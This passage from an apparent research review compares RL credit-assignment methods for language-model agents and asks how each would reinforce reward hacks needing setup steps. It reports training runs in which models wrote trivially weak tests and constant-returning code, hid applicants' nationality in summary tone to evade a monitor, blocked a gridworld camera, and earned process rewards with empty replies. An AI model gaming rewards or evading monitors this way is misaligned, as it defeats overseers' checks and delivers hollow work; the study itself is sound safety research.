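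This is the most direct evidence that a shared advantage produces useful token-level credit. But the gaps in the batch-size comparison were on the order of thousandths, while the standard error of a single difference can reach 0.04 before the adjustment for alternatives. The result therefore applies to averages over many tokens and doesn't show that GRPO reliably identifies a particular decisive step.

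Two changes to batching gave further support. Training programs often split a large batch into several smaller updates, which can separate responses to the same prompt. Cheng and colleagues kept those responses together, and also waited to run each update until it had enough successes and failures. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary batches | Same prompt together | Balanced rewards | Both |
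|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.8% |

The largest gain is hard to interpret because ordinary training of the 7B model collapsed, so part of the gain came from greater stability. Putting successes and failures into separate updates made performance much worse, as the hypothesis predicts.

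*Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reaches the related conclusion that groups provide a baseline and also prevent false penalties on failed responses. But *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got good results without any groups. With the same loss and data, training on 128 prompts with one response each and on 32 prompts with four responses each gave final accuracies within 0.5 points of each other. With one response per prompt, tokens can't cancel across answers to the same question, although tokens common to many prompts can still cancel. Cancellation within a group may help, but it doesn't seem necessary for successful training on maths.

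### Rare successes

The value gap between reinforced and suppressed tokens shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all responses failed or nearly all succeeded. A reversal means the update reinforced tokens with lower value than the ones it suppressed. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of responses with the opposite outcome.

A hack that needs preparation is likely to first appear as the only success in its group. GRPO then can't separate the weak tests that set up the hack from an irrelevant choice that also occurs only in that episode, such as the variable name in the worked calculation. If the maths result carries over to agents, the hidden credit would be least reliable when the hack is new, and would identify the setup better once the group contained several hacks and several failures.

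Many agent updates may contain no comparison. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) trained models with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The gradient was exactly zero in 43% of records for a 4-billion-parameter model and 49% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Balancing rewards would reduce this problem but could also reinforce a rare hack. If hacks were the only successes on hard tasks, waiting for more successes would give hacks a larger share of each update.

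Cheng and colleagues' measurements are also limited to training on single maths answers of up to 8,192 tokens, with no tools or environment. Their output-layer approximation agreed with the full model on the direction of a token's change only about 70% of the time, although the masking test gave similar results with both. Their derivation covers only one small update, and *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that making more updates from the same batch can reverse whether high- or low-probability tokens dominate the change.

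### Good early moves in failed agent episodes

Evidence from agents suggests that cancellation can leave useful early moves with a net penalty. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. They counted the first search in a failed episode as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful episode. By training step 140, about 60% of failed episodes began with a correct search, so GRPO was penalizing many correct first searches.

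The probability of the first action fell faster than that of the second. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time. Late in training, this update made the successful responses less likely on more than half of the questions. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had already found that GRPO could fail to make correct single-turn answers more likely, or even make them less likely. Deng and colleagues attribute the effect in agents to failed responses that resemble successful ones and contain tokens the model considers unlikely. Cheng and colleagues found strong coupling in such cases.

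The probability of particular words can fall without the behaviour becoming rarer. Correct first searches became more common in failed episodes while the exact wording of first actions became less likely, so the model may have been finding more ways to phrase a good search. A setup move such as writing weak tests could spread in the same way, even as any one version of the tests became less likely.

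Training eventually collapsed in all four models. Deng and colleagues prevented this by penalizing updates that make successful responses less likely. The penalty raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 35.0% to 48.0%. It covers any response with a non-negative advantage, so it would also discourage updates that make the weak tests in a successful hack less likely.

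Hu and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model a Python tool for maths problems. Under GRPO, the model stopped calling the tool, a useful intermediate action, within about 200 steps. Under their own method, it still made 3.25 calls per episode at step 600 and scored 37.0% on average, against 30.3% for GRPO. Like GRPO, their method penalizes every token of a failed episode, but it averages the loss within each episode so that long failures don't get more weight than short ones. The two runs also differed in their baselines, clipping and filtering of outdated episodes, so the comparison doesn't isolate why the model stopped calling the tool under GRPO.

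## Training experiments comparing credit methods on maths and coding tasks

If a method credits useful early steps more accurately, models trained with it should solve more problems. Several studies have tested this by training the same starting model with different methods. The tasks, which cover maths, coding, shopping and household chores, have no known hacks, so the results are evidence about how well each method teaches useful behaviour.

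### VinePPO against PPO, GRPO and RLOO

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. They fine-tuned each model on worked solutions, then started every method from the fine-tuned model. Each method trained on 64 episodes per question, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and a limit of 1,024 tokens. VinePPO also sampled its default nine continuations at each boundary between reasoning steps.

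PPO's settings came from a wide search, and VinePPO used the same ones. GRPO and RLOO also started from these settings, but only their penalty for drifting from the starting model was tuned further. The comparison between VinePPO and PPO is therefore more careful than the comparisons with GRPO and RLOO.

VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, with a larger lead on MATH. The extra sampling slowed its training steps, which averaged 583 seconds for the 7B model, against 312 for PPO. But VinePPO needed 2.8 times fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy, so it took about two-thirds of the time. For the 1.1B model, it needed nine times fewer steps and, according to Kazemnejad and colleagues, a third of the time. Their average step times for that model, 380 seconds for VinePPO and 80 for PPO, imply a little over half the time, so the one-third figure may depend on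 which part of the run they measured.

On the 1.1B model, accuracy rose as the number of continuations at each boundary increased from one to three to nine. Runs with more continuations also learned faster in wall-clock time.

VinePPO's advantage over PPO more likely came from less noisy credit than from bias in PPO's critic. The search over λ covered 0.95 to 1 and selected λ = 1, where a bad critic doesn't bias the average update. At that setting, PPO's credit for a token includes the effects of everything that happens after it, whereas VinePPO credits a step only with the change in value across that step.

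In one published example, the model finds the vertex of a parabola in eight steps and gets the right answer. VinePPO gave 0.2 to the second step and 0.5 to the third, which together complete the square, and zero to the other six. These advantages sum to 0.7, so the value at the start was about 0.3. PPO with λ = 1 and a perfect critic would have given 0.7 to each of the first two steps, 0.5 to the third and zero to the rest. RLOO would have given all eight steps the same credit, about 0.7 on average. Both methods would therefore have credited the first step, which only rewrote the equation and received zero from VinePPO.

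Kazemnejad and colleagues describe value estimation as the only difference between their PPO and VinePPO runs. But the runs also assigned credit over different horizons, since VinePPO compares neighbouring values while PPO with λ = 1 uses the final reward. A run that combined VinePPO's value estimates with λ = 1 would have separated these two changes.

### How the critic's accuracy changed along an answer

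To check PPO's critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each step of the 7B model's answers on MATH and treated their average reward as the step's true value. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy rose during training, reaching 65% by the end. VinePPO's estimates, each averaged over nine continuations, were correct 70% to 90% of the time throughout training.

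Picking the best of five possible next steps was harder. PPO's critic stayed near the 20% accuracy of random guessing for most of training, while VinePPO picked the best step with high accuracy.

The critic's error also grew as an answer went on, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorisation for early steps because they resemble its training data, while later steps are more varied. VinePPO's estimates improve because the outcome becomes more certain. If nearly all continuations from a point succeed, nine of them are enough to show this.

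A critic that learned only how hard each problem was, and predicted the same value at every step, would show the same pattern. Its error would be small at the start, when the true value is still close to the average for that problem, and would grow as the true value moved towards 0 or 1. Yet it would give no early step any credit of its own, so accurate early predictions don't show that a critic credits early tokens well. The near-chance results on choosing among next steps suggest that the real critic was not much better at distinguishing steps.

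With λ = 1, a critic that knows only the problem's difficulty has mild consequences for an early token, which gets roughly the credit that RLOO would give it. With a low λ, the same critic would give almost no credit to an early step whose benefit came much later. VinePPO's estimates are also noisiest near the start of an answer, where outcomes are often least certain.

### SAO and single-episode training

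GRPO can't compute an advantage until every episode in a group has finished. When some episodes take much longer than others, the model may have changed by then since it wrote the first one. SAO, which Z.AI later used to train GLM-5.2, avoids this wait by sampling one episode per prompt and training on it as soon as it ends. It uses a critic because it has no group to provide a baseline.

To make that critic accurate, Hou and colleagues pretrained it and updated it twice for every update to the model. They also froze its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, because training them produced large, unstable gradients. Their version of GAE skips the computer's outputs.

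SAO also changes the clipping rule to ignore any token whose probability has risen or fallen beyond set limits since the model wrote it. GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps without this rule and trained stably with it, so the fair comparison is between SAO and GRPO with the same rule. The table gives scores in per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. SWE-Bench Verified is a checked set of 500 software issues. The other two columns are maths benchmarks on which the model could run Python, and training for these started from a version fine-tuned to do so.

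| Training | SWE-Bench Verified | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0 | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 27.0 | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 29.8 | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO, critic updated once per step | not tested | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, all critic layers trained | not tested | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Single episodes, running-mean baseline | not tested | 79.8 | 55.3 |

SAO leads GRPO by 2.8 points on coding, or 14 tasks out of 500. That is about one standard error if we treat the two scores as independent, so it is weak evidence by itself. The two maths leads are 3.8 points, averaged over 16 evaluation runs, and 4.0 points, averaged over 4. SAO and GRPO performed similarly at first and diverged only after about 400 training steps.

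The run in the last row also used one episode per prompt, but it had no critic and gave every token the same credit. Its baseline was the mean of the last eight rewards on that prompt. Its performance ended close to where it started, so single-episode sampling alone can't explain SAO's gains.

Token-level credit may not explain these results, because a mean of old rewards lags behind a model that is improving. In a separate simulation, Hou and colleagues repeatedly changed which writing style earned the reward, and training recovered more slowly with a running mean than with a critic. A critic therefore supplies a more current baseline as well as different credit for different tokens. Hou and colleagues also don't say whether the running-mean run used the new clipping rule. GRPO without the rule scored 84.2% and 54.8% before it collapsed, not far from the running-mean result.

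The missing experiment is a run that keeps SAO's critic but uses only its prediction for the prompt, so that every token gets the same credit, $R - V(s_0)$. If that run matched SAO, SAO's gain over GRPO would come from the baseline and the fresher episodes. If it did no better than GRPO, token-level credit would be the better explanation.

Hou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of credit by comparing token-level with turn-level credit. After 400 steps, the token-level version scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 and 66.8% on BeyondAIME. A version that gave every token in a turn the same advantage, based on the critic's prediction at the turn's last token, scored 87.3% and 62.8%. Another version, which averaged the critic's predictions over each turn, scored 85.8% and 60.5%.

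These runs all used a critic and single episodes, though the turn-level versions also changed how λ was calculated. The result suggests that differences within a turn matter. It is weaker evidence about long-range credit, because turn-level credit can still differ between turn 5 and turn 50.

### Learning with an untrained critic

SAO's pretrained critic isn't public, so researchers at the Chinese company JD.com tested what happens without it. In *Li²SAO*, they built a reproduction called LiSAO, whose critic starts as a copy of the model and gets only ten steps of training before the model's updates begin. They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on maths problems in two settings. In one, the model wrote a single answer, and in the other it could use Python over up to 16 turns.

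They then added a remedy, also called Li²SAO, which starts with groups of eight and gives the model GRPO's uniform credit while the critic learns. During this phase, the critic predicts each episode's reward minus the group's mean, so it can't do well just by recognizing easy problems. It learns only from the part of each response that differs from a response with the opposite outcome, and is penalized further if it doesn't rank successes clearly above failures. Once its predictions are good enough, training switches permanently to single episodes and token-level credit. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.

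| Method | Single answer, step 100 | Single answer, step 500 | Python, step 100 | Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

LiSAO was well behind GRPO at step 100 in both settings. By step 500 it was ahead on tool use but still slightly behind on single answers. *Li²SAO* concludes that token-level credit helps separate an early plan, a tool call and a later mistake, but adds little to a group baseline when the task is a single answer.

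The explanation for LiSAO's slow start is convincing for tool use. When its model updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −5, meaning it predicted far worse than always guessing the average would. Explained variance reached zero at around step 36, and until then the credit for an early plan was mostly critic error. It rose to 0.4 by step 200, and LiSAO's deficit narrowed as the critic improved.

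The timing doesn't fit as well on single answers. The critic's explained variance had reached zero by step 30, but LiSAO's training accuracy fell behind GRPO's only after about step 50. Starting with an untrained critic may have harmed the model's later learning, but something else could also have slowed it down.

The contrast between the two settings is also uncertain. LiSAO's final lead on tool use is 1.4 points, measured on 90 problems, and training started from a different version of the model in each setting. The full Li²SAO method beat GRPO by more on single answers (3.4 points) than on tool use (2.8 points).

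Li²SAO switched to token-level credit at step 142 for single answers and step 137 for tool use. At step 100, when it still used a uniform advantage like GRPO's, it already led by 7.4 points on single answers. Token-level credit can't have caused that lead, but the runs' different clipping rules could have. On tool use, the lead grew from 0.8 points before the switch to 2.8 at the end, which is more consistent with a benefit from token-level credit.

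*Li²SAO* also compared the methods on coding, with episodes of up to 300 turns. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved after 200 training steps. DAPO and GSPO are variants of GRPO that also give a whole episode a single advantage. GSPO applies clipping to the whole response at once.

| Method | Credit within an episode | General model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 21.6 | 49.2 |
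| GRPO | uniform | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| DAPO | uniform | 24.2 | 53.0 |
| GSPO | uniform | 25.8 | 53.6 |
| LiSAO | by token | 25.4 | 53.2 |
| Li²SAO | uniform, then by token | 27.2 | 54.2 |

LiSAO solved four more tasks than GRPO with the general model and two more with the coding model. GSPO, which credits all tokens equally, beat LiSAO with both models. Li²SAO solved the most tasks, but only seven more than GSPO with the general model and three more with the coding model. On this evidence, token-level credit helps no more than a better clipping rule, even in long coding episodes, where it should help most.

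Single-episode training did save time. On the maths tasks with Python, 500 steps took 48.7 hours with GRPO and 33.1 with Li²SAO. Dividing the same eight GPUs more suitably for GRPO reduced its time to 39.6 hours.

### GiGPO and credit for individual turns

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same environment state, such as the same page of a shop's website. GiGPO therefore needs no critic or extra continuations. For each action, it calculates the discounted future reward and subtracts the average for all the actions taken from that state. It adds the result to GRPO's advantage for the whole episode.

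They tested it on ALFWorld's household tasks, which allow up to 50 steps, and on WebShop, where an agent finds and buys a product. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds. The GiGPO row is for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
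| RLOO | 69.7 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 13 points, which is much larger than the gaps in the coding experiments. The comparison between the two methods is also cleaner, because both use the same number of episodes per group and neither has a critic. Removing GiGPO's state-level comparison lowered performance most on the harder tasks. GiGPO's extra calculation took about half a second in a training step of about six minutes.

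PPO did much worse than GRPO with the smaller model and slightly better with the larger one. Feng and colleagues used the same settings for every method, and they note that PPO needs more tuning, so these results may understate what a good critic can do.

GiGPO's gains depend on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states appeared more than once. By the end of training, most appeared six to eight times, which suggests that all eight episodes followed similar paths. A repository can change in far more ways than a household simulation, which has a limited number of rooms and objects. If no two agents reach the same state, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

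The discounting also reduces the credit for slow preparation. Suppose two agents start from the same state, and one earns its reward after 5 more turns while the other needs 45. With a discount factor of 0.95, chosen only for illustration, their rewards would count for 0.77 and 0.10. GiGPO would then give the first agent's action more credit, even though both agents succeeded. This would favour a short honest solution over a hack with a long setup, but also a quick hack over careful work.

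### How denser credit can mislead

More detailed credit relies on smaller samples. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which eight episodes reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes action B and also succeeds.

If we ignore discounting and use the version of GiGPO that divides by the standard deviation, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so action B gets an advantage of +0.38. The six successful uses of A also get +0.38, but the failed one gets −2.65, which brings A's average to −0.05. The update therefore favours B, based on a single episode.

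This is mostly noise, though Li and colleagues call it a bias. If B is worse than A, it will fail more often on other visits and lose the credit it gained. But a rare action may not get many other visits before the model changes. They found that the share of states with this kind of uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training, as the model settled on its preferred actions and tried others only occasionally.

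Their method, ECPO, first moves each action's average reward towards the average for the state:

$$\tilde{\mu}_u = \frac{n_u \bar{G}_u + \kappa \mu}{n_u + \kappa}.$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of times action $u$ occurred, $\bar{G}_u$ is its average reward, $\mu$ is the state's average, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\kappa = 1$, the correction halves B's apparent advantage over the average, from 0.125 to 0.0625.

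That correction alone wouldn't help in this example, because ECPO next divides by the standard deviation of the corrected averages, which is so small here that B's advantage rises to 1.37. ECPO then limits the advantage with a final weight, which measures how much of the variation in rewards the choice of action explains. Here the choice explains about 2%, so B's final advantage is at most 0.03.

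With the 1.5B model, ECPO improved on GiGPO by 5.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop. With the 7B model the gains were smaller, from 90.8% to 91.9% on ALFWorld and from 72.4% to 74.7% on WebShop. Feng and colleagues reported 75.2% on WebShop for GiGPO without division by the standard deviation, slightly above ECPO's 74.7%, so that version of GiGPO might do as well as ECPO there.

A newly discovered setup move would resemble action B, because it would occur once and precede a reward. GiGPO could reinforce it strongly in that episode, while ECPO would probably not do so until the move had occurred several times. ECPO would be just as slow to credit a reproduction script that the agent had tried only once. Both methods would still add GRPO's advantage for the whole episode, which is +2.65 for the only successful episode in a group of eight.

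### Credit from a judge

*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge each turn. The judge receives the task, up to five earlier turns, and the current turn with its result. It labels whether the current turn made progress, used the available information properly, and complied with the task's requirements.

Fixed rules convert these labels into a number. Progress adds 0.5 and good use of information adds 0.3, but a turn with both gets only the larger of the two. Losing earlier progress or misusing information subtracts 0.6. Compliance can't raise the credit, but a serious violation caps it at −0.9 however much progress the turn made. Separate programmatic checks cap the credit for failed commands and for repeated identical failures. The method then centres the credits within the group and adds them to GRPO's advantage.

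On three agent benchmarks, ProCAP averaged 50.4 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 65.1 with a 9-billion-parameter one, which were 4.1 and 9.9 points above GRPO's scores. These results also imply that, with the smaller model, the best competing method with turn-level rewards scored 44.5, below GRPO's 46.3. Adding poorly designed credit signals can therefore be worse than adding none.

ProCAP's turn credit depends on how the judge classes a turn at the time, rather than on an estimate of the turn's value. When the agent writes weak tests at turn 5, the judge has no information about whether a hollow function will follow at turn 50. The tests get negative credit if the judge flags them as a violation, even if they later help to earn a reward, and positive credit if it classes them as ordinary progress, even if the agent never exploits them.

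The judge's signal also remains when all eight episodes receive the same reward. If every episode in a group succeeded by hacking, GRPO provides no learning signal, but ProCAP could still penalize any flagged turn whose credit was below the average for the group's turns. In a mixed group, the large advantage that GRPO gives a rare success could outweigh the penalty.

### Which early moves could earn a reward

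None of these experiments measured hacking, and the graders left little room for hacks that need preparation. The maths problems have fixed answers, so nothing a model writes early can make a wrong answer pass. In the coding experiments, *Li²SAO* scored each change in a fresh container, on a clean copy of the repository, after restoring the protected test files. An agent would therefore have gained nothing by weakening those tests earlier in the run. A wrong fix could still pass if the tests were incomplete, but exploiting that gap takes no preparation.

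Legitimate preparation, such as finding the right file, reproducing a bug or searching a shop's catalogue well, could increase reward. The policy gradient reinforces this preparation in the same way as the setup for a hack, so the results are relevant to both. But the main comparisons use final scores, which can also rise because a model makes fewer mistakes near the end. A more direct test would train models on the same coding tasks with different methods and count how often each model takes a particular preparatory action, such as writing a reproduction script.

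VinePPO's results suggest that it would need fewer updates than PPO or GRPO to reinforce a setup move that already leads to reward fairly often. The model can complete the solution from many useful maths steps in a good share of its continuations, but the setup for a new hack may not lead to reward that often. In the worked calculation, when each continuation from the setup had a 1% chance of success, all nine samples failed 91% of the time. VinePPO's lead on maths is therefore poor evidence of how quickly it would reinforce the setup for a newly discovered hack.

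## Training experiments in which models learned reward hacks

Farquhar and colleagues studied hacks that need preparation by building tasks that invite them, then training the same model with and without credit passing from later steps back to earlier ones. Most other experiments on learned reward hacking use GRPO and involve hacks that fit in a single answer. They are good evidence of how fast rewarded cheating can spread, but much weaker evidence about steps that prepare for a later hack.

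### Weak tests that made coding easy

The leap-year example simplifies one of these tasks. In the original, the agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a short Python problem and writes ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The agent then reads the problem and its own tests, writes the code, and receives a reward equal to the fraction of those tests that the code passes. Each problem also has ten to twenty reliable tests, which measure how well the code really works.

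Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. This left room for improvement during training, although they believe the prompt also affected exploration in subtle ways.

The way the reward was calculated encouraged weak tests. The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the code, so the agent would have lost at most 0.1 if the scoring model had given weak tests a zero. The code also lost 0.002 for each character. The paper calls this length penalty small, but it took between 0.2 and 1.0 off typical answers, when passing every test earned only 1. A 250-character solution would lose 0.5, while a 30-character function that returns its input would lose 0.06. Weak tests therefore helped even an agent that could solve the problem, because they let it submit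 shorter code.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test-writing step with its own score plus the later reward for the code, while MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credited it only with its own score. Both methods used the same rewards and ten random seeds each.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the measured reward rose to a high level, but the agent's code did badly on the reliable tests. The agent trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better code. Both agents tried the multi-step hack during training, so MONA's success isn't due to its agent never finding the hack.

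The published transcripts suggest that the hack developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning already tended to write narrower tests than the MONA agent. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of every word, its test inputs were all single words or empty, while the MONA agent's included whole sentences. By about step 500, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. On a sorting problem, it tested with an already sorted list and wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on functions that returned a constant. This fits the worked calculation, in which weak tests and code that didn't solve the problem each earned more reward as the other became more common.

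The result is less informative about particular credit methods. Farquhar and colleagues used a policy gradient with a second language model as value estimator, a batch size of 16 and a small replay buffer of past episodes. The algorithm resembles PPO in having a critic, but the remaining details are proprietary to Google, including how it turned the critic's predictions into advantages. The experiment compared passing the code's reward back to the tests with not passing it back. GRPO, VinePPO and PPO with λ = 1 all pass it back, so each would give the model the same incentive to write weak tests.

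The setup also came only one turn before the exploit, and each turn had a limit of 4,096 tokens. The task doesn't show whether the agent would have learned a setup that came 45 turns earlier.

MONA also can't prevent hacks that need only one step. In this task, the agent could still have written code that recognized each test input and returned the expected output.

### Loan summaries that hid nationality

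In a second task, the same kind of agent summarized a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, using only the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that the reward always favoured accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones. The sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned +1 and any other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

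Across five seeds, ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same, near the best possible without using nationality.

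To test how much the hack depended on the agent's own later behaviour, the researchers gave the summaries to a frozen Gemini model and compared its decisions with the trained agent's. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did almost as well as the agent. It already tended to reject applicants whose summaries sounded negative, so the agent only had to learn the setup. Later in training, the agent did much better than the frozen model, which suggests that the agent had learned to read its own signals.

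Farquhar and colleagues call the early version a single-step hack because it needed little coordination. For credit assignment, though, the reward was still delayed, because the loan decision came at a later step than the summary. The early version resembles the leap-year task with a high exploit rate from the start, where writing weak tests has a large advantage immediately. A setup move should be much easier to learn when the model already tends to use the exploit it prepares for than when the model has yet to discover that exploit.

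### Continuations from a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues then kept MONA's short horizon but changed how each summary was scored. A frozen model used the summary to make a loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's score. The summary received no reward from the agent's own decision. The agent still quickly learned to encode nationality in the tone, and changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decisions.

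This experiment comes closest to testing VinePPO's kind of credit on a hack that needs a setup move. Much as in VinePPO, an early move gets credit if it leads continuations to a reward, whether or not the designer would approve of how they earn it. Restricting each update to one step does not protect against such hacks once the score for that step includes the final outcome.

VinePPO is even closer to another method in the paper's list of ways to score a step, in which the AI system itself completes the task in a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues say that with a perfect simulator, this method gives similar incentives to ordinary reinforcement learning. VinePPO fits that description if it restarts from a correct snapshot, and its average update is the ordinary policy gradient.

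VinePPO differs mainly in sampling continuations from the current model rather than a frozen one. In the worked calculation, the advantage of writing weak tests rose from 0.01 to 0.43 as the exploit rate rose from 1% to 50%. If the continuations came from a frozen model that exploited weak tests 1% of the time, the advantage would stay near 0.01, however good the trained agent became. VinePPO could therefore teach the coordinated hack that emerged late in the loan task under ordinary reinforcement learning. A frozen model would give that hack less credit because it can't decode the agent's signals as well.

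The number of continuations may also matter. VinePPO averages several, while the loan experiment scored a summary from one full episode rolled out with the frozen model. Training still produced the hack with this less reliable score, probably because the frozen model responded so readily to tone.

The experiment shows that credit from continuations can teach a setup move. It had no GRPO or PPO run for comparison on this point, so it doesn't show whether such credit teaches the move faster than other methods do.

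### Longer horizons in a gridworld

In a third task, Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent optimized. On a small grid, usually four squares by four, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so it is clearly a preparatory step.

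They trained the agent by value iteration, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones and computes exact values in a task this small. They stopped the calculation after $M$ steps, so rewards more than $M$ steps away had no direct effect on the current action. The agent also received an approval score for each action, based on the value function of a policy that behaved as intended.

With $M = 1$ (MONA) and accurate approval scores, the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon $M$ grew, it increasingly learned to block the camera. When the approval scores were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but over a range of horizons it still did so without hacking. In a variant with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared.

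Lowering λ in PPO doesn't have the same effect as shortening the horizon. An accurate critic would still credit the agent for blocking the camera, so PPO could learn the hack even with λ = 0.

The appendix repeats the experiment with a neural network and a standard PPO program, in ten trials for each training method. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, a setup move that needed a later exploit, while PPO with MONA learned the intended behaviour. But episodes lasted at most 50 actions, which made this a much easier test than an agent's episode of 100,000 tokens. Even with λ = 0.95 and an uninformed critic, the first of 50 actions would still receive 8% of the final error.

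Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The policy unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a policy trained from scratch had taken to learn the intended behaviour. This is evidence that removing credit for later rewards can reverse an established setup habit, as well as make an agent less likely to discover one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't always find the profitable strategy. In an auction task that the researchers left out of their main results, two agents could both earn more by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, and their rewards briefly rose, but they settled into bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect that longer episodes and updating two agents at once made the strategy harder to learn. The task required cooperation between agents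 rather than a setup move by one agent, but it shows that an incentive and some successful attempts may not be enough for training to learn a strategy.

### Changing how step rewards combine

Another way to change credit is to change how rewards from different steps combine. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained Qwen models on maths with a process reward model that scored every reasoning step. The usual rule credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score from that point on:

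$$G_t = \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) \quad \text{for } t \le w, \qquad G_t = 0 \quad \text{for } t > w,$$

where $w$ is the worst step in the response. In practice they use a smooth approximation that gives the lowest scores the most weight.

The table shows an example from their training, in which the final answer was wrong. The first three steps planned the solution and the other six carried it out. I calculated the individual scores from differences between the published sums. The credits do not include baselines.

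| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

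The sum strongly reinforces planning and discourages attempts to solve the problem. The model learned to exploit this by writing plans without solutions. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% at the start.

With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3%. Hacking still appeared around step 270, when the reward from the process model rose while the rate of correct answers fell. The model had learned to earn high scores with empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." Checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

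One of the hacks came from a faulty baseline that subtracted an average score at every step, so responses with more steps had more subtracted. The model learned to put everything into one very long step. A baseline normally leaves the average update unchanged, but this one depended on the number of steps, which the model could control. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem with a separate baseline for each token that didn't depend on the number of steps.

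These experiments show that credit rules can strongly affect hacking, but the hacks needed no setup. Each planning step earned a high score as soon as the model wrote it, whereas writing weak tests earns nothing until the code passes them. Using the minimum step score instead of the total also changes the objective, because the model now maximizes its worst score. If the whole response received a single score, the two rules would give the same result.

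### GRPO and hacks that fit in one answer

GRPO's uniform credit can reinforce a simple hack quickly. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small Qwen model to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table. The reward depended only on the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint that had mistakes in earlier pairs but the correct last pair, so copying the hint earned full reward.

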